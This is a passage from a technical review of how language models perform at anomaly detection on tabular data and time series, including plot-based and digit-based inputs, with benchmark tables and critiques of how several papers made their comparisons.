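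A long job description has more tokens than a short one, and hence a higher total score, so AnoLLM divides the score of each free-text column by its number of tokens. Category names don't need this correction, because the product of a name's token probabilities is the probability of the category.

On ODDS, AnoLLM with a 135-million-parameter model averaged 0.884, against 0.879 for KNN and 0.847 for an isolation forest. AnoLLM's score is not comparable with GPT-4's 0.741, because Tsai and colleagues trained every detector on half of the normal rows and used all the columns. KNN scored 0.879 in this set-up but 0.707 in the one used for GPT-4.

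AnoLLM did better on six tables that contain categories or text, averaging 0.803. The best of twelve other detectors, a neural method called SLAD, averaged 0.746. Despite its high average, AnoLLM did poorly on vehicle-insurance fraud. About 11% of the test rows in that table are anomalies, so flagging every row would give an F1 of 0.20. AnoLLM's F1 was 0.16, and none of the other detectors reached 0.20 either.

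### Ordering columns by cause

*CausalTAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces AnoLLM's random column orders with orders that put causes before effects. In the paper's example, a job with a high salary and low educational requirements looks anomalous until the model reads in the job description that the work is extremely hazardous. If the description comes first, the model can take the hazard into account when it reaches the other columns.

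The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads sample rows and proposes broader factors, such as "compensation", which combines salary and benefits. A second language model then gives every row a value for each factor.
2. A standard causal-discovery algorithm estimates which factors influence which, and how strongly.
3. A solver looks for column orders that respect as much of this influence as possible. It keeps several orders that reach at least 90% of the best total, since no single order may satisfy every relation.
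4. The score multiplies each column's contribution by the number of factors the column belongs to.

Because of the weights in the last step, the score is no longer the probability of the row, so column order would matter even with a perfect model. The weights also remove any column that belongs to no factor.

The table gives AUROC on the six mixed tables, with the 135-million-parameter model for both language-model methods.

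| Table | KNN | SLAD | AnoLLM | CausalTAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake job posts | 0.636 | 0.603 | 0.800 | 0.873 |
| E-commerce fraud | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lymphography | 0.860 | 0.964 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Seismic activity | 0.738 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.783 |
| Vehicle insurance | 0.524 | 0.556 | 0.569 | 0.581 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.605 | 0.640 | 0.766 | 0.766 |
| Average | 0.727 | 0.746 | 0.803 | 0.834 |

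The newsgroup table has a single text column, so ordering and weighting cannot change its score. On the job posts, ordering alone raised AUROC from 0.800 to about 0.844, and adding weighting raised it to 0.873. Three causal-discovery algorithms gave almost the same result.

It is less clear whether causal knowledge produced the gain. Wang and colleagues took AnoLLM's scores on these tables from its paper and trained their own models for up to 18,000 steps, whereas AnoLLM was trained for 10,000 on the job posts and 2,000 on the others. Longer training could explain part of the difference. They also seem to have swapped two F1 scores on vehicle insurance. They list 0.162 for CausalTAD and 0.091 for AnoLLM, but AnoLLM's paper gives 0.162 for AnoLLM, and the printed averages add up only if the two numbers are switched. If so, CausalTAD had a lower F1 score than AnoLLM on this table.

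On ODDS, Wang and colleagues report 0.835 for CausalTAD and 0.788 for AnoLLM. The AnoLLM score comes largely from their own rerun and is well below the 0.884 that Tsai and colleagues reported. On the ionosphere table, AnoLLM scores 0.127 in one paper and 0.909 in the other. Three rows of the newer results (lymphography, mammography and seismic activity) match AnoLLM's published results in all fourteen numbers, and CausalTAD's column contains the score of AnoLLM's larger model. This looks like a copying error, and the ODDS comparison is weak evidence until someone repeats it.

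### Where a language model has an advantage

The clearest gains are on free text. AnoLLM scored 0.800 on the fake job posts and 0.766 on the newsgroup articles, while the best other detectors scored 0.755 and 0.671. Those detectors received each text as an average of word vectors, a technique from 2013 that discards word order, so a classical detector with modern text representations might close much of the gap.

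AnoLLM's advantage nearly disappears on tables without free text. *LLM as Detector* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reran it on twelve tables of numbers and categories, where it averaged 0.697, against 0.694 for a neural method called ICL and 0.681 for KNN. A program written by a language model to score the rows did better, at 0.741. Data preparation can matter more than the choice of detector. On e-commerce fraud, KNN scored 1.0 in the AnoLLM paper but 0.50 in the rerun. In the AnoLLM paper, Tsai and colleagues included the time between sign-up and purchase, and leaving it out could explain the difference.

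Pretraining on text helps little when the data contains only numbers. Tsai and colleagues repeated the ODDS test with the same network starting from random weights, and it averaged 0.867, only 0.017 below the pretrained version. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did slightly worse than the one with 135 million. Networks designed for tables are a strong alternative. *FlexTab* (2026) beat most other detectors on ADBench, a larger collection of tables, when it had no labels to learn from.

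The AnoLLM results don't yet show that meaningful column names help, though they should, since a model that has learned what "age" and "number of pregnancies" mean could spot an impossible pair without having seen one. On the nine ODDS tables listed with real column names, the pretrained model scores 0.016 higher on average than the randomly initialized one, about the same difference as on the whole collection. One small table of spinal measurements accounts for the entire difference. Models this small may have learned too little about the world to use the names. *ReTabAD* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that restores such context to anomaly-detection tables.

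A model is also most likely to recognize tables with readable names. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) found that language models had memorized many popular tables word for word and made better predictions on them than on tables released after training. The models still did fairly well on the new tables, which Bordt and colleagues attribute largely to general knowledge.

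A model can benefit from earlier exposure to a table even if it cannot recite it. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, tested seven models with multiple-choice questions, such as which of five rows occurs in a table. They found clear signs of exposure for four of eight well-known tables. Their threshold is low, because a model only has to beat random guessing, which it might do using general knowledge of the subject. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that these effects appear mainly where column names or categories are meaningful, and lists the Pima diabetes table, which is part of ODDS, among the high-risk cases.

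Earlier exposure to the data probably explains little of the ODDS results. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 one unnamed column at a time, which left few clues for recognizing the dataset, and it scored only 0.596 on the Pima table. A randomly initialized version of AnoLLM, which had not been trained on any tables before fine-tuning, did almost as well as the pretrained one. But Tsai and colleagues ran that comparison only on ODDS. The job posts and newsgroup articles were also public before they trained AnoLLM, so earlier exposure could account for some of its lead on text.

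## Asking for anomalies, or forecasting and measuring the error

A language model can detect anomalies in a time series in two ways. In direct prompting, the model identifies the anomalous readings. In forecast-residual detection, the model only predicts the next readings, and a program flags real readings that differ strongly from the prediction. Forecast-residual detection uses a language model much as older pipelines use ARIMA, but without fitting it to the signal. Alnegheimish and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024 in a framework called SigLLM, and several later studies build on it.

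### Voting on direct answers

A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Alnegheimish and colleagues therefore collected ten answers per window and applied two votes. A reading passed the first vote in a window if at least a share α of the ten answers flagged it. It passed the second if it had passed the first in at least a share β of the overlapping windows that contained it. The best values for Mistral 7B were α = 0.4 and β = 0.9. Each reading appeared in about five windows, so at least four of the ten answers had to flag it in all five.

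This would be a strict filter if the model's mistakes were independent. Suppose the model flags a normal reading in 30% of its answers and an anomaly in 70%. The normal reading gets at least four votes in 35% of windows, so it passes in all five only 0.5% of the time (0.35⁵). The anomaly passes 95% of the time. But after both votes, Mistral's precision was only 0.22, so nearly four in five alarms were false. The model probably repeated the same mistakes across answers and windows, which voting cannot remove. For some windows, the models repeatedly flagged more than half the values, and the study discarded these results.

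### From forecast to alarm

For forecasting, the model predicted the five readings that followed each window. The windows advanced one reading at a time, so the model predicted each reading from five windows, with ten samples per window. The program took the median across windows and reduced the ten samples to one prediction x̂ₜ, using their mean, median, 5th percentile or 95th percentile. The error eₜ was either |xₜ − x̂ₜ| or its square.

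An optional step smoothed the errors with an exponentially weighted moving average:

sₜ = a × eₜ + (1 − a) × sₜ₋₁

With a = 0.2, smoothing shrinks a single error of 10 to 2, while ten successive errors of 5 build up to 4.5. Smoothing therefore helps detect long anomalies but hides short ones. On a set of synthetic Yahoo series whose anomalies are mostly single readings, smoothing the squared errors cut F1 from 0.32 to 0.01. On counts of tweets, it raised F1 from 0.22 to 0.73.

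The program raised an alarm when the error was more than four standard deviations above its mean, calculated over a sliding window a third as long as the series. This rule has trouble with long anomalies. Suppose the error is h during an anomaly and zero elsewhere, and the anomaly fills a share f of the window. The mean is then fh and the standard deviation is h√(f(1 − f)), so an alarm requires

h > fh + 4h√(f(1 − f))

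which is true only if f is below 1/17. A steady error that fills more than about 6% of the window pushes the threshold above itself. Real errors fluctuate, so their peaks may still trigger an alarm, and the study counted any overlap with a labelled anomaly as a hit.

Inaccurate forecasts also raise the threshold, because they produce large errors on normal readings. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that language models used as zero-shot forecasters often have low accuracy because they are sensitive to noise.

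### The first results

Alnegheimish and colleagues tested both methods on 492 signals in 11 data sets from NASA, Yahoo and Numenta. The table gives F1 averaged over the data sets. It includes two neural networks: AER, which combines reconstruction with forecasting, and Anomaly Transformer, which detects anomalies from how readings relate to their neighbours.

| Detector | Mean F1 |
|---|---|
| AER | 0.75 |
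| LSTM prediction error | 0.65 |
| ARIMA | 0.58 |
| Matrix profile | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B forecasts, best setting for each data set | 0.53 |
| Anomaly Transformer | 0.47 |
| Moving average | 0.46 |
| Mistral 7B forecasts, best single setting | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B, direct prompting | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, direct prompting | 0.13 |

The study's headline forecasting score of 0.53 uses the best of 16 combinations of sample summary, error and smoothing for each data set, and finding the best one requires the labels. The score appears to put forecasting ahead of a moving average, but no single combination averaged more than 0.41. The best single combination still beat the moving average on five data sets, including both from NASA, but scored below 0.02 on two of Yahoo's. The study also used the labels to choose α and β for direct prompting, which still did poorly.

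Direct prompting mostly found values that were extreme compared with those around them, and it even missed some readings outside the normal range of the whole series. Its recall with Mistral was 0.31, compared with 0.51 for forecasting with the best settings. Forecasting also raised fewer false alarms, with a precision of 0.61.

Both methods were expensive. Direct prompting with GPT-3.5 cost $834 in total, or $1.69 per signal. Forecasting with GPT-3.5 cost about $4.30 per signal on a sample of 22, so the whole collection would cost roughly $2,100. Each signal took between half an hour and two hours to process, while the deep-learning detectors took less than an hour to train. For live monitoring, a single window took about five seconds.

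### A stronger model and a fuller prompt

GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and were weak even by 2024 standards. But *Can LLMs Serve As Time Series Anomaly Detectors?* (Dong, Huang and Cao, 2024) concluded that GPT-4 and Llama 3 also could not detect anomalies in time series when used directly.

A more detailed prompt changed the result for GPT-4. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Deliver Accurate and Interpretable Time Series Anomaly Detection*, tested a November 2023 version on Yahoo's series and two collections of metrics from internet services. Their method, LLMAD, prints an index beside each reading and gives the model rules for judging the data, including a warning that anomalies are very rare. It also retrieves two anomalous stretches and one normal stretch that resemble the new data, using dynamic time warping, which compares series while allowing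 for differences in speed. LLMAD then has the model check the overall trend, look for local deviations and reconsider each candidate.

LLMAD averaged an F1 of 0.76, while a detector based on a language model's forecasting errors averaged 0.13. The best trained network, TFAD, averaged 0.73. These scores use point adjustment and the best threshold for each detector, so they are probably too high. Under a stricter score that ignores alarms raised more than a few readings after an anomaly begins, LLMAD averaged 0.59 and TFAD 0.60.

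The choice of model mattered more than the retrieved examples. Without the examples, GPT-4 still averaged 0.60, but replacing it with GPT-3.5 in the full method cut the average to 0.28.

LLMAD had labelled anomalies and written rules, while the forecasting detector had neither, so the comparison does not establish that direct prompting is better than forecasting. The forecasting detector also scored only 0.02 on Yahoo, whereas Mistral's forecasts in the other study scored between 0.36 and 0.83 on the collection's four parts. The two studies scored their detectors differently, but a gap this large suggests that Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared LLMAD with a poor version of forecasting.

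### Simulated spacecraft faults

Liu, Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in January 2026 with two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B. Their benchmark, ATSADBench, simulates faults in a spacecraft's star sensor and gyroscope. In each run, a sensor's output freezes at one value, shifts by a constant amount, or drifts away from the true value. The detector receives either one signal or several. When it receives several, the fault is either in a sensor used to steer the craft, so its effects spread, or in a backup sensor, where they don't.

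Half of the test readings are anomalous, so a baseline that flags every reading has an F1 score of 0.67. The table compares the language models with TFMAE and GCAD, two neural detectors trained on normal telemetry.

| Detector | One signal | Several, backup sensor | Several, active sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-alarm baseline | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, direct prompting | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
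| Qwen3, direct prompting | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| TFMAE | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3, forecasting | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| GCAD | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Forecasting beat direct prompting for both models, but it beat the always-alarm baseline only on single signals, and only by 0.04. The language models' large lead over GCAD on single signals is less impressive because GCAD did far worse than that baseline. GCAD detects anomalies from changes in how signals influence one another, so a single signal gives it little information.

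With several signals, the language models performed worse than the baseline. Short windows may again be part of the reason, since the forecasting windows shrank from 1,000 readings to 20. Liu, Luo and colleagues also found that the models flagged normal fluctuations in other signals as anomalies.

The averages for single signals combine very different scores for different faults. Qwen3's forecasts scored 0.97 on drifting sensors but 0.51 on frozen ones, and DeepSeek-V3's scored 0.82 and 0.54. Forecasting works poorly on frozen sensors because the freeze causes an error only at first. Once the repeated value fills enough of the window, the model predicts it correctly and the error disappears. When asked directly, Qwen3 scored 0.78 on frozen sensors, the best of any detector. Neither method is therefore best for every fault, even with the same model.

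Liu, Luo and colleagues also measured how long the models took to raise an alarm. On single signals, DeepSeek-V3 with direct prompting took an average of 4.2 windows. The windows started 50 seconds apart, so the average alarm came more than two and a half minutes after the first window that contained the fault. With forecasting, both models averaged 1.2 windows, so the alarm usually came in the first one. Delays were also fairly short with several signals, but this means little because accuracy on those windows was near chance with forecasting too (41% to 57%), and a detector that raises alarms at random will soon raise one during a fault.

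The longest unbroken run of alarms covered 55% to 68% of a fault when the models forecast single signals, but less than 10% when they forecast several. An operator would see alarms switching on and off throughout the fault.

Adding examples to the prompt raised F1 for direct prompting but may not have improved detection. With one normal stretch and three synthetic anomalies as examples, F1 rose by 11 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 28 points for Qwen3, to about 0.58 and 0.62. But the share of windows classified correctly stayed at about half, and the unbroken runs of alarms became much longer. This would happen if the models simply raised more alarms, because F1 then moves towards 0.67 even if detection doesn't improve.

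### A real satellite failure

Liu, Luo and colleagues also tested Qwen3's forecasts on 45 channels of telemetry from a satellite that failed on 12 July 2022. A gyroscope fault spread through the attitude control system and eventually damaged the satellite's structure. The test segment lasts 2,000 seconds, and the fault starts halfway through.

Qwen3 raised an alarm promptly when the fault began. It had raised two false alarms in the preceding 1,000 seconds, lasting 37 and 19 seconds. At that rate, an operator would get about 170 false alarms a day, though 1,000 seconds is too short for a reliable estimate. Adding an example of normal telemetry to the prompt removed both false alarms and gave an F1 of 0.94. When the example was instead the most similar normal stretch retrieved from past data, Qwen3 raised a false alarm lasting more than four minutes.

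The result with the added example is well above the baseline of 0.67 and much better than Qwen3's scores on simulated faults with several signals. But it comes from a single failure, and the same kind of example raised Qwen3's average F1 on the simulated faults by only four points.

### Several signals from real machines

In 2026, Baranov, Alnegheimish and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Industrial Signals*, extended SigLLM's forecasting method to several signals, in work published by the Prognostics and Health Management Society. They again used Mistral 7B and considered four ways to write the signals as text. For the readings 50, 30 and 100, followed by 55, 28 and 104, the four strings are:

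- 50,30,100,55,28,104 (one value after another)
- 050030100,055028104 (one block of digits per time step)
- 001530000,001520584 (hundreds digits first, then tens, then units)
- d0:50,d1:30,d2:100,d0:55,d1:28,d2:104 (a label for each signal)

The extra signals did not improve detection on NASA telemetry. With them, F1 was 0.40 on data from the Mars rover and 0.39 on data from the SMAP satellite. The single-signal version scored 0.43 on both, though it had the advantage of using the best setting for each data set. Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, scored 0.50 on the rover data and 0.40 on the satellite data, while AER scored 0.66 and 0.76.

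The second test used two and a half years of wind turbine readings, taken every ten minutes, with a known two-month anomaly. All but one of the detectors forecast a reading from the 40 before it. To save computing time, the detectors predicted only every hundredth reading, so an alarm could come almost 17 hours late.

| Forecasting method | F1 on the wind turbine |
|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 0.53 |
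| Mistral 7B, several signals | 0.31 |
| Cisco's time-series foundation model | 0.29 |
| Mistral 7B, one signal | 0.13 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.11 |

Mistral's forecasting errors were 4.8% smaller on average with several signals than with one, but repeating the last value detected the anomalies better than either version. The test is very small, with one anomalous period in each of four signals. The scores are consistent with four detections for the repeated value and two for Mistral with several signals, with seven false alarms each.

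The ranking also changed when Baranov and colleagues varied how far ahead the methods predicted. No method was consistently best, and most scores were below 0.25. The language-model pipelines took hours to process the turbine data, while the foundation models took minutes.

Forecasting may be the wrong approach for this anomaly. The turbine moved into a different operating state and stayed there for weeks, so each reading was easy to predict from the one before. Baranov and colleagues also grouped the values from the first quarter of the data into 100 clusters and measured how far later values lay from the nearest cluster. These distances showed the change clearly, especially in one signal.

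### Numbered readings without the seasonal pattern

*Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor performance of language models under direct prompting to two weaknesses. The models struggle to understand how a complex series changes over time and to say exactly where an anomaly is.

Their remedy has a part for each weakness. First, a program splits each reading into a repeating seasonal component sₜ, a slower trend τₜ and a remainder rₜ:

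xₜ = sₜ + τₜ + rₜ

It then subtracts the seasonal component. In the series 20, 30, 20, 30, 20, 30, 30, 30, 20, 30, the seasonal component alternates between −5 and +5. Subtracting it gives

25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 25, 35, 25, 25, 25

The contextual anomaly in the seventh reading is now an obvious spike, because the program has already handled the part of the task that depends on the order of the readings.

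Second, the prompt gives every reading with its index, as in "(6, 35)", so the model no longer has to count readings to say where an anomaly is. The model returns the start and end of each anomalous stretch.

Park, Jung and colleagues report that this method beat 21 earlier prompting strategies on AnomLLM, Zhou and Yu's benchmark of synthetic series, and raised F1 by up to 66.6%. *Structured Frequency-Domain Evidence for LLM-Based Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Seo, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four models and adds a step that supplies information about the signal's frequencies. The table shows F1 for text-only prompts.

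| Model | Earlier prompt | Indices, seasonal pattern removed | Frequency information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 76B | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

A detector that never reports an anomaly scores 0.32 on this benchmark, apparently because it gets a perfect score on every series without one. All four models scored below 0.32 with the earlier prompt, but three of them scored much higher than 0.32 with the new prompt.

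The indices seem to matter more than removing the seasonal pattern. When Qwen2.5-VL had indexed readings and a plot, removing the pattern raised its average F1 only from 0.65 to 0.67. F1 rose on trend anomalies (0.60 to 0.72) and frequency anomalies (0.24 to 0.34) but fell on single-point anomalies (0.88 to 0.78).

### Supplying the frequencies

Frequency anomalies remained the hardest kind. Seo and colleagues calculate the frequencies with a Fourier transform and describe them in the prompt. One summary covers the whole series and gives its main period, its three strongest frequencies and the balance between slow and fast variation. It also gives the spectral entropy:

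H = −(1 / log K) × Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the signal's power at the kth of K frequencies. H is 0 when all the power is at one frequency and 1 when it is spread evenly. A second summary gives the main frequency and the entropy for each overlapping window of 64 readings, which shows roughly where the rhythm changes. For a series of 1,000 readings, the two summaries lengthen the prompt by about 10%.

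Seo and colleagues first checked whether the model needed this help. Qwen2.5-VL identified the period of a simple wave to within 10% in 24.5% of cases from indexed readings, and in 95.5% with the summary of the whole series. The second figure mostly measures copying, because the summary states the period. When asked whether the rhythm changed, the model was right 11.5% of the time from indexed readings and 90.5% of the time with the window summaries. All the series in that test contained a change, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

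When the prompt included a plot, adding frequency information raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 on AnomLLM from 0.67 to 0.74. The largest gain was on trend anomalies, from 0.72 to 0.87. F1 on frequency anomalies rose only from 0.34 to 0.41, even though the prompt now described the frequencies. On series without anomalies, the false alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%.

Seo and colleagues found that frequency summaries raised Qwen2.5-VL's F1 even when they came from a different series, from 0.67 with no summaries to 0.71. This was about half of the gain from the correct summaries, so some of that gain does not come from the information itself. The extra instructions may have changed how the model responds, for instance by making it more likely to report anomalies.

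The summaries helped the stronger models less. With a plot in the prompt, they raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.012 (the 95% confidence interval includes zero) and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 0.014. On a quarter of the benchmark, they raised GPT-5.1's F1 from 0.76 to 0.77 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.74 to 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.76 on the same series without the summaries, so the newer models were no better at the task.

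### Against other detectors on TSB-AD

Park, Jung and colleagues also used data from TSB-AD to compare their method with 16 detectors that don't use language models. They conclude that language models have an advantage in some situations because they can reason about context. Seo and colleagues reproduce the comparison for eight groups of series, with the best detector from each of three families: classical methods, neural networks and time-series foundation models. USAD is a neural network that reconstructs its input.

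| Detector | F1 on eight TSB-AD groups |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with frequency information | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, method of Park, Jung and colleagues | 0.37 |
| Spectral residual | 0.31 |
| Chronos | 0.25 |
| USAD | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, earlier prompt | 0.07 |

This is the best result for direct prompting on real data among these studies, because the language model beats the other detectors without labelled examples or point adjustment. However, the comparison does not use VUS-PR, TSB-AD's main measure, and covers only eight groups, about a third of the benchmark's univariate data.

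Seo and colleagues later added eight more groups of series. Average F1 over all 16 groups fell to 0.25 for the method of Park, Jung and colleagues and to 0.28 with frequency information, which implies averages of about 0.14 and 0.16 on the new groups. Seo and colleagues give no scores for other detectors on the new groups, so the new series may be harder for every method, or the language model's lead may be limited to the first eight groups.

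## Reading a series as digits or as a plot

A model that accepts images can receive a series as a plot instead of a string of digits. Engineers usually look for anomalies in plots too. A plot avoids some of the counting and length problems that digits cause, but it discards information that the digits keep.

### What each format keeps

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into square patches, often 14 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, so the model processes the picture and the words of the prompt as one sequence. The number of tokens the picture takes depends on its size, not on how many readings it shows. A plot of 40,000 readings therefore takes no more tokens than a plot of 400 at the same size, while 40,000 readings written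 as digits can take 200,000 tokens.

The saving comes with a loss of detail. Xie and colleagues limited their plots to 1,500 pixels on each side, and their longest series has 40,969 readings, so each column of pixels has to hold at least 27 of them. A large spike still shows as a vertical line, but the order of the readings within a column is lost. One huge spike can also hide smaller anomalies, as it can with rounding, because stretching the vertical scale to fit it squeezes all the normal readings into a row or two of pixels.

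A plot also loses exact values, because the model has to estimate each reading from the height of the line. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.2437 and 0.2441 look the same. But a plot preserves shape, so a drift too slow to notice in a short window of digits shows up as a slope. The labelled time axis also lets the model locate an event without counting readings.

Metrics plotted together can be hard to tell apart. In *Introducing ARFBench*, Abou-Amal, Cohen and colleagues explain that they often could not plot a series without repeating colours or letting lines cover one another. Half of the series in their benchmark have more than ten lines. To keep the plots legible, they left the metrics' names off most of the crowded ones and put them in the prompt, which makes it hard to match a name to a line. Text avoids this problem because each name can stay next to its readings.

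### Controlled tests on synthetic series

Zhou and Yu compared the two formats on four models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, InternVL2 76B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They generated their own series because public benchmarks have unreliable labels and mix different kinds of anomaly. Each kind had 400 series of 1,000 readings:

- The contextual point set is a sine wave with short noisy stretches.
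- The out-of-range set is random noise with large spikes.
- The trend set is a slowly rising wave that sometimes climbs much faster or falls for a while.
- The frequency set is a sine wave that briefly runs three times as fast.

The models had to return the start and end of each anomaly. Zhou and Yu used 13 prompts that presented the series as digits and eight that presented it as a plot. To check whether merely attaching a picture changed a model's ability, they added a small blank image to the questions of a general knowledge test. The scores of the three models they checked changed by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

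The table shows each model's best affiliation F1 with digits, then with plots. The last two columns show the scores for a detector that never raises an alarm and for an isolation forest.

| Anomaly | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | InternVL2 76B | Qwen-VL-Chat | No alarms | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual point | 0.43, 0.95 | 0.47, 0.73 | 0.38, 0.70 | 0.06, 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
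| Out-of-range | 0.51, 0.82 | 0.43, 0.77 | 0.36, 0.76 | 0.07, 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Trend | 0.21, 0.67 | 0.26, 0.58 | 0.47, 0.54 | 0.13, 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Frequency | 0.54, 0.44 | 0.51, 0.29 | 0.33, 0.38 | 0.03, 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Models did better with plots than with digits in 14 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions were Gemini and GPT-4o mini on frequency anomalies. Zhou and Yu conclude that models detect anomalies better from images than from text.

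The size of the advantage is misleading for trend anomalies. In the trend data, 57.5% of the series have no anomaly, and a model gets full marks on those if it reports nothing. GPT-4o mini scored exactly 0.575 with every plot prompt that contained no worked example. It evidently reported no anomalies in any trend series with those prompts, so its rise from 0.26 to 0.58 does not show that it could detect trend anomalies.

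The isolation forest, by contrast, flags something in almost every series. On the series that do contain an anomaly, it averages about 0.67 for three of the four kinds. This is close to the median of 0.68 that Lyu found for random scores, so the forest's column is a rough guide to what guessing achieves.

When given digits, no model beat both of these simple detectors on any kind of anomaly. When given plots, Gemini, GPT-4o mini and InternVL2 clearly beat both on contextual point and out-of-range anomalies. Only Gemini did so on trends, and no model did on frequency changes. So the evidence for plots is strong for anomalies that stand out from their surroundings and weak for the rest. The models may have missed frequency anomalies because these last only 16 readings on average in this test, which makes them about as wide as one patch on a plot 1,000 pixels wide.

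Even Gemini's good results on plots were imprecise. With the basic plot prompt, its affiliation F1 on contextual point anomalies was 0.94, but its ordinary precision was 0.52, with a recall of 0.91. It flagged most of the anomalous readings and many normal ones around them. This would be good enough to direct an engineer to the right part of a graph, but not to mark exactly when a fault began.

### Length and number format

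Models did badly on digits partly because the strings were long, and shortening the input can help more than the lost detail hurts. When Zhou and Yu used interpolation to cut the series from 1,000 readings to 300, Gemini's score on frequency anomalies rose from 0.34 to 0.54, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.21 to 0.49. Most other scores also improved, though InternVL2's score on out-of-range anomalies fell from 0.30 to 0.25.

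No single way of writing the numbers worked best for every model and anomaly. Qwen-VL-Chat scored zero with most of the digit prompts and did best when the prompt also listed the mean, median and trend. Putting spaces between digits raised GPT-4o mini's trend score from 0.12 to 0.26, but almost all of the 0.26 came from series in which it correctly reported no anomaly.

Most of the digit prompts also didn't number the readings, so the models had to count them. With later prompts that numbered each reading and removed the seasonal pattern, Qwen2.5-VL scored an F1 of 0.56 on the same benchmark without a plot and 0.67 with one. A plot still helps when the digits are easier to use, but probably by less than the 2024 results suggest.

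### Reasoning, repetition, arithmetic and eyesight

Zhou and Yu also tested several ideas about how models process a series, including the idea that step-by-step reasoning would help. They either added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt or included a worked example with written reasoning, and concluded that neither improved detection. Qwen-VL-Chat's scores fell most overall. Its score on frequency plots dropped from 0.42 to 0.08 when they asked it to think step by step. The largest single drop was InternVL2's on out-of-range plots, from 0.76 to 0.34, while GPT-4o mini's score on the same plots barely changed (0.75 to 0.77).

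The effect of reasoning was less uniform than Zhou and Yu's summary implies. With one worked example, reasoning raised Gemini's score on frequency plots from 0.28 to 0.44. These models also predate those trained specifically to reason, so the result may not apply to current systems. Xie and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made little difference to reasoning models on their benchmark, but they did not report a run with reasoning turned off.

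Research on forecasting suggested that language models may continue a periodic series because they tend to repeat earlier text. If so, a little noise should hurt detection from digits much more than detection from plots, since noise breaks the exact repetition of tokens but hardly changes the look of a wave. Instead, noise lowered scores similarly in both formats. On frequency anomalies, Gemini's best score fell from 0.54 to 0.45 with digits and from 0.44 to 0.37 with plots. Zhou and Yu therefore rejected the idea. However, the digit scores were no better than guessing even without noise, so there may have been no detection ability for the noise to reduce.

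To test whether detection depends on arithmetic, Zhou and Yu taught the models to add incorrectly. The prompt contained a false rule, attributed to a mathematician, that one should add each pair of digits without carrying. Under this rule, 678678 + 123123 is 791791 instead of 801801. A control prompt taught the usual method. With the false rule, Gemini's accuracy on five-digit additions fell from 100% to 12%, but it still answered every logic question correctly.

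The false rule mostly left detection unchanged. On trend plots, Gemini scored 0.60 with the correct rule and 0.59 with the false one. The one large exception was InternVL2, whose score on out-of-range plots fell from 0.75 to 0.34, though the difference disappeared when the prompt included an example of detection. The test also covers only one kind of arithmetic. Noticing a reading of 30 where 20 should be requires comparing numbers, which a rule about carrying might not affect.

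The last experiment tested whether models miss the same anomalies as people. People notice a reversal of direction more easily than a gradual acceleration. Zhou and Yu therefore made a set of "flat" trends in which the anomaly is an acceleration so slight that it can be found only by calculating the average slope. Five people found none of 20 such anomalies but an average of 17.2 of 20 obvious ones. The models scored about the same on flat and ordinary trends, so Zhou and Yu concluded that the models do not share this human limitation.

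That conclusion is doubtful for most of the models. The flat set has the same share of anomaly-free series as the ordinary one, so a model that reports no anomalies scores 0.575 on both. Equal scores are informative only if the model can detect ordinary trends, and only Gemini beat 0.575 on the ordinary set.

Researchers have since repeated the comparison between plots and text with newer reasoning models. Xie and colleagues used GPT-5, and *TimeRLM* (2026) includes text and image versions of GPT-5.5. ARFBench does not repeat the experiments on repetition, arithmetic or flat trends, so those conclusions apply only to the four models from 2024.

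### Questions from real incidents

ARFBench, which Xie and colleagues released in April 2026, uses data from software failures instead of synthetic waves. It has 750 multiple-choice questions about 142 series from 63 incidents at the monitoring company Datadog. The series come from graphs that engineers posted in chat while dealing with the incidents. In ARFBench, an anomaly is a stretch of data that an expert engineer would investigate.

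The questions have three levels of difficulty. The easiest 111 ask only whether there is an anomaly. Another 306 ask which metrics the anomaly affects, when it starts and ends, how large it is and what type it is. The hardest 333 show two series and ask whether their anomalies are correlated or which came first. Multiple choice avoids disputes over the exact boundary of an anomaly, because the model only has to pick the closest time.

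A vision-language model with access to the engineers' discussion suggested the answers, and the researchers then checked and corrected them by hand. The models under test received the data and a caption describing what the series measured, but not the discussion.

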